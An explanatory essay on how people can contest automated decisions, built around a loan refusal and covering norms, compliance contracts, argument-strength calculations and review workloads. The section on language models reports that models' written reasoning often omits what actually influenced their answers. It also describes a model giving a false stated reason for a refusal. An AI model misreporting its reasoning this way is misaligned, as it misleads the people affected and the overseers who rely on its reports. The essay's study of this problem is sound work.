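Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, whose work helped separate justification from explanation, argue that a system should be able to provide both. They say a justification must rest on a norm, a standard that defines a good decision independently of the system.

The norm that justifies a decision must be independent of the system that made the decision. A lender cannot justify a refusal by saying "We refuse people who score below 400", because its own model produced the score and every refusal would then justify itself. The lender could instead use the norm "We lend to people who are likely to repay, and we count only payments that they were able to make", because a score can fail to satisfy it.

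This helps the applicant if she really did pay late because her bank's systems were down. If the lender only explains that the missed payment lowered her score by 30 points, she has little to dispute, because that is true. With a justification, she learns that the lender deducts the points because people who miss payments often fail to repay loans. She can then answer that her bank's technical fault has no bearing on her reliability. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, similarly argue that people who want to contest a decision need to see its rationale, and that a transparent system is not enough.

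Henin and Le Métayer built a tool called Algocate to show how users could contest a system's decisions. When a user challenges a decision, the tool produces evidence for and against that decision by reference to the norms. Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea is sound but the tool is hard to use, because someone must first write all the norms in formal logic and rank the strength of the arguments.

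The objection is serious for a lender. Its policy might include both "late payments count against applicants" and "applicants are not responsible for technical faults", and nobody may have decided which takes priority. To build a formal system, the lender would have to settle every such conflict in advance. But a smaller version would still be useful. The lender could write down its ten most important norms and leave the remaining conflicts to a reviewer, who would have to give reasons.

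### Checking a decision against explicit norms

*Contestable Black Boxes*, the paper by Aler Tubella and colleagues, proposes a procedure for checking a contested decision without opening the model. Before using a system, the organisation writes a *compliance contract*, a formal list of conditions that the system's behaviour must meet. It does so in four steps:

1. **Elicitation.** Developers and lawyers identify the laws and policies that apply. For an airline's pricing system, these include competition and consumer law.
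2. **Interpretation.** They turn vague standards into conditions that somebody can check. In the Lufthansa case, the airline had to show that its prices were comparable to those of earlier years. The paper suggests a concrete version, under which the prices in a booking class may differ by at most 30% from the five-year average for the same class, route and day. Another condition is that cheaper classes must sell out before the airline offers more expensive ones.
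3. **Formalisation.** They write the conditions in a language that software can check.
4. **Negotiation and validation.** Managers, engineers and lawyers discuss whether the conditions capture the law correctly, where possible with users and regulators.

When somebody contests a decision, a monitoring program compares the recorded events with the contract. It could check every decision, but the paper warns that this might be slow and expensive, and suggests that checking only contested decisions may be preferable. The system's compliance would then depend on people complaining. A lender could cheaply reduce this dependence by also checking a random sample of uncontested decisions.

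Suppose the lender's contract has two conditions:

- The lender refuses an applicant only if her score is below 400.
- It counts a missed payment only if the creditor has confirmed it.

The refusal meets the first condition because the recorded score is 390, but it breaches the second if the lender never asked the creditor. A contract with only the first condition would have allowed a wrong decision, so the applicant's chances of a successful challenge depend heavily on which conditions the lender chose to include.

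Even under the fuller contract, the refusal would satisfy both conditions if the creditor had mistakenly confirmed the missed payment. Aler Tubella and colleagues accept that their method works best when the rules are clear, concern the system's own behaviour and depend little on the outside world. A bank statement from the applicant is evidence about the outside world, so a person has to read it.

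Making the contract authoritative also carries a risk. The paper particularly recommends that regulators approve the conditions, because the organisation could then dismiss a complaint by showing that it had complied with them. Yet the 30% limit is one interpretation of "comparable" prices. Consumers complained about Lufthansa because its fares had risen by up to 30%, and this limit would let an airline raise the price of a class from an average of €100 to €130. People should therefore be able to contest the conditions as well as the system's compliance with them.

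Keeping a full record can also conflict with data protection, since the GDPR limits how long a lender may store personal data. As a partial solution, the paper proposes recomputing the contested decision with the monitoring program running. This would detect some breaches without a complete history, but the lender would still need the applicant's original data and the right version of the model.

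### Computational argumentation

A compliance check shows the applicant whether the lender followed its rules, but does not let her add an argument of her own. *Computational argumentation*, a branch of AI, can let her do so. It represents information as arguments that support or attack one another, and calculates which conclusions can be accepted.

According to *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, by Leofante and colleagues at Imperial College London, a contestable system needs a model, a method for explaining its outputs, and a method of *redress*, which revises the model or its decision after a successful challenge. The challenger also needs grounds for the objection, and both sides need a way to interact.

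The paper illustrates this with a loan system that uses three rules: people who have a job and no career breaks count as continuously employed, continuously employed people get a loan, and everyone else is refused. A parent who was refused after taking parental leave could object without knowing the reason. If an explanation lists "career breaks" as the decisive factor, she can point out why she took them. If she sees the rules, she can make the stronger objection that the definition of continuous employment is biased against people who take parental leave. The lender could then add an exception for parental leave, which would also help later applicants who took it.

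DF-QuAD, a rule published in 2016, shows how a system can calculate the effect of an objection. Every argument has a starting strength *v* between 0 and 1. Let *s* be the combined strength of the arguments that support it and *a* the combined strength of those that attack it. Its final strength is:

- *v* + (1 − *v*) × (*s* − *a*), if the support is stronger
- *v* − *v* × (*a* − *s*), if the attack is at least as strong

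If two arguments with strengths *p* and *q* are on the same side, their combined strength is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so adding another argument cannot push the total above 1.

Suppose the lender uses this rule in place of its scoring formula. "Refuse" starts with a strength of 0.5, and the lender refuses an applicant if the final strength of "refuse" is at least 0.6. The only supporting argument, "She missed a payment", has a strength of 0.6. The final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the lender refuses her.

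She now sends a bank statement showing that she paid on time. The system adds this as an attack on "She missed a payment", with a strength of 0.9:

- "She missed a payment" falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06.
- "Refuse" falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.53.

This is below 0.6, so the refusal is overturned. Both sides can see which objection changed the result and by how much. If the lender responds with a new argument, for example that the statement covers a different account, the system recalculates.

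### Who sets the strengths?

The outcome depends on the numbers in this calculation, and somebody has to choose them. With the values above, the applicant's evidence needs a strength of more than two thirds to overturn the refusal. Suppose she relies instead on her bank's outage, and the lender gives that argument a strength of 0.5. "She missed a payment" then falls only to 0.3 and "refuse" to 0.65, so the refusal stands.

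A lender could make this line of objection useless by setting the starting score for "refuse" at 0.6 instead of 0.5. The score would still be 0.6 after she had completely disproved the missed payment, so the lender would still refuse her, even though the system had accepted her evidence and shown her the calculation.

A lender should therefore have to justify the strengths like any other rule. For instance, it could publish a rule that an official bank statement always outweighs an unconfirmed entry, and an authority could test whether realistic evidence can ever reverse a refusal. Such a test would be easy to run, which is an advantage over a human reviewer with unwritten standards. Still, judgments about evidence are rarely as precise as a number such as 0.9 makes them look.

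Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the lender wants to approve everyone who will repay, so good evidence should persuade it. They leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides have opposing interests. Opposing interests also raise doubts about argument strengths that one side sets alone.

### Does the argument match the model?

In the calculation above, the decision is computed from the arguments, so defeating one of them changes the decision. Most lenders that use machine learning would instead use a neural network or a similar model and add the arguments as an explanation. The applicant could then defeat "She missed a payment" in the explanation, but the network's output would still be 390 points.

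Leofante and colleagues want explanations to be *faithful*, meaning that they reflect how the model actually reached its decision, and *robust*, meaning that two people with similar data do not get drastically different explanations. Researchers can translate neural networks into networks of arguments, but a translation small enough for a person to follow usually has to leave out detail, which may have decided a particular case.

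Redress can also change the neural network directly. The paper describes FIND, a method for text classifiers that uses word clouds to show users which words parts of the network respond to. Users can switch off a part that relies on something irrelevant, and developers then retrain the rest of the model to work without it. This can reduce bias, but it changes the whole model and suits an expert better than someone refused a loan.

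The Imperial College researchers wrote in 2024 that combining these parts into a complete contestable system would take considerable engineering. For a simple credit decision, a lender could avoid much of that work by using a model that people can read, such as the formula in the loan example. Correcting an input would then change the score directly, and the lender would not have to keep a separate explanation consistent with the model.

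### Systems built on language models

A lender might also ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read an application and recommend a decision with reasons. The model generates these reasons as text, and they may not describe what caused the recommendation, even though they can read like a careful justification.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning included what had influenced their answers. They put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at the cases in which a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old and the test used exam-style questions, so the percentages may not apply to a current model that assesses loans. The result is still a good reason not to treat a model's stated reasons as a record of how it decided.

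A challenge could fail completely if the model's stated reason for a decision is not the real one. Suppose the model recommends refusing an application because of a falsely recorded missed payment, but writes that the applicant's income is too low. She sends new payslips that resolve the income objection, but the model recommends refusal again with a different reason, and she never learns about the false entry.

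Rerunning the case is a better test of what influenced the recommendation than reading the model's reasons. The lender can remove the missed payment, keep everything else the same and see whether the recommendation changes. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the lender should run each version repeatedly. If the model recommended refusal in 18 of 20 runs with the entry and in 3 of 20 without it, the entry clearly affected the recommendation, even if the written reasons did not mention it.

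For this to work, the lender has to keep the full instructions it gave the model, the documents the model received, and the model's exact version and settings. If the lender rents the model from an AI company that later withdraws that version, nobody can repeat the original decision. The lender could then at least have a human decide the case from scratch.

At a conference in 2025, Gabriel Freedman and colleagues, also at Imperial College, presented a method that combines language models with computational argumentation. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength, and a fixed rule such as DF-QuAD then calculates the verdict. A person who disagrees can change a strength or add an argument, and the verdict responds predictably. When the researchers tested the method on checking whether claims were true, it was about as accurate as common ways of prompting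 a model.

This solves part of the problem. The verdict depends only on the visible arguments and their strengths, so the applicant would not waste effort contesting a reason that played no role. However, the language model still chooses those arguments and strengths by a process that nobody can fully inspect. It is also easier to score a system on checking factual claims than on deciding who should get a loan or a benefit.

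### Review at scale

*Challenging decisions made by algorithm* discusses submissions that raised the concern that human review could be far too much work for a team. This concern is more serious for some organisations than for others. If a lender refuses 10,000 people a month and 8% of them object, it has 800 cases to review. At half an hour each, they take 400 hours, or roughly the work of three full-time employees. A lender of that size can probably afford to employ them. A social media company with millions of appeals cannot spend half an hour on each.

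Sending the most doubtful cases to the most experienced reviewers can save time. A lender could find these cases by looking for applicants about whom equally good models disagree. But Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the applicant's data are correct when they treat such disagreement as a sign of error. If ten models all receive the same false record of a missed payment, they may all refuse the applicant. The level of disagreement between models is therefore a poor basis for rejecting an objection about facts, which a reviewer can often settle quickly by checking a document.

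Better tools can also help the people who advise those affected. In *Humans in the contestability loop*, researchers worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting a welfare fraud detection system. The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions interactively, and they wanted short, simple explanations. This supports the case for letting a reviewer or adviser rerun a decision. The researchers evaluated the interface designs but did not test whether clients win more challenges.

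Shubham Atreja and colleagues tested AppealMod, a tool for handling content moderation appeals, for four months in a Reddit community with more than 29 million users. The tool prompted some banned users, chosen at random, for more information before a volunteer moderator saw their appeal. Moderators had to review only 30% of these users' initial appeals, yet they granted about as many as in the comparison group. The extra step seems to have discouraged mostly weak appeals.

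A lender could copy this by asking for a bank statement at the start, which would give the reviewer something to check. It should be careful about adding further steps, because a person who has been refused a loan or a benefit may have less time and more at stake than a banned Reddit user. The trial also counted the appeals that moderators granted but not the deserving users who gave up, so a lender that adds this step should contact a sample of the people who abandon their objection and check whether it was right to refuse them.
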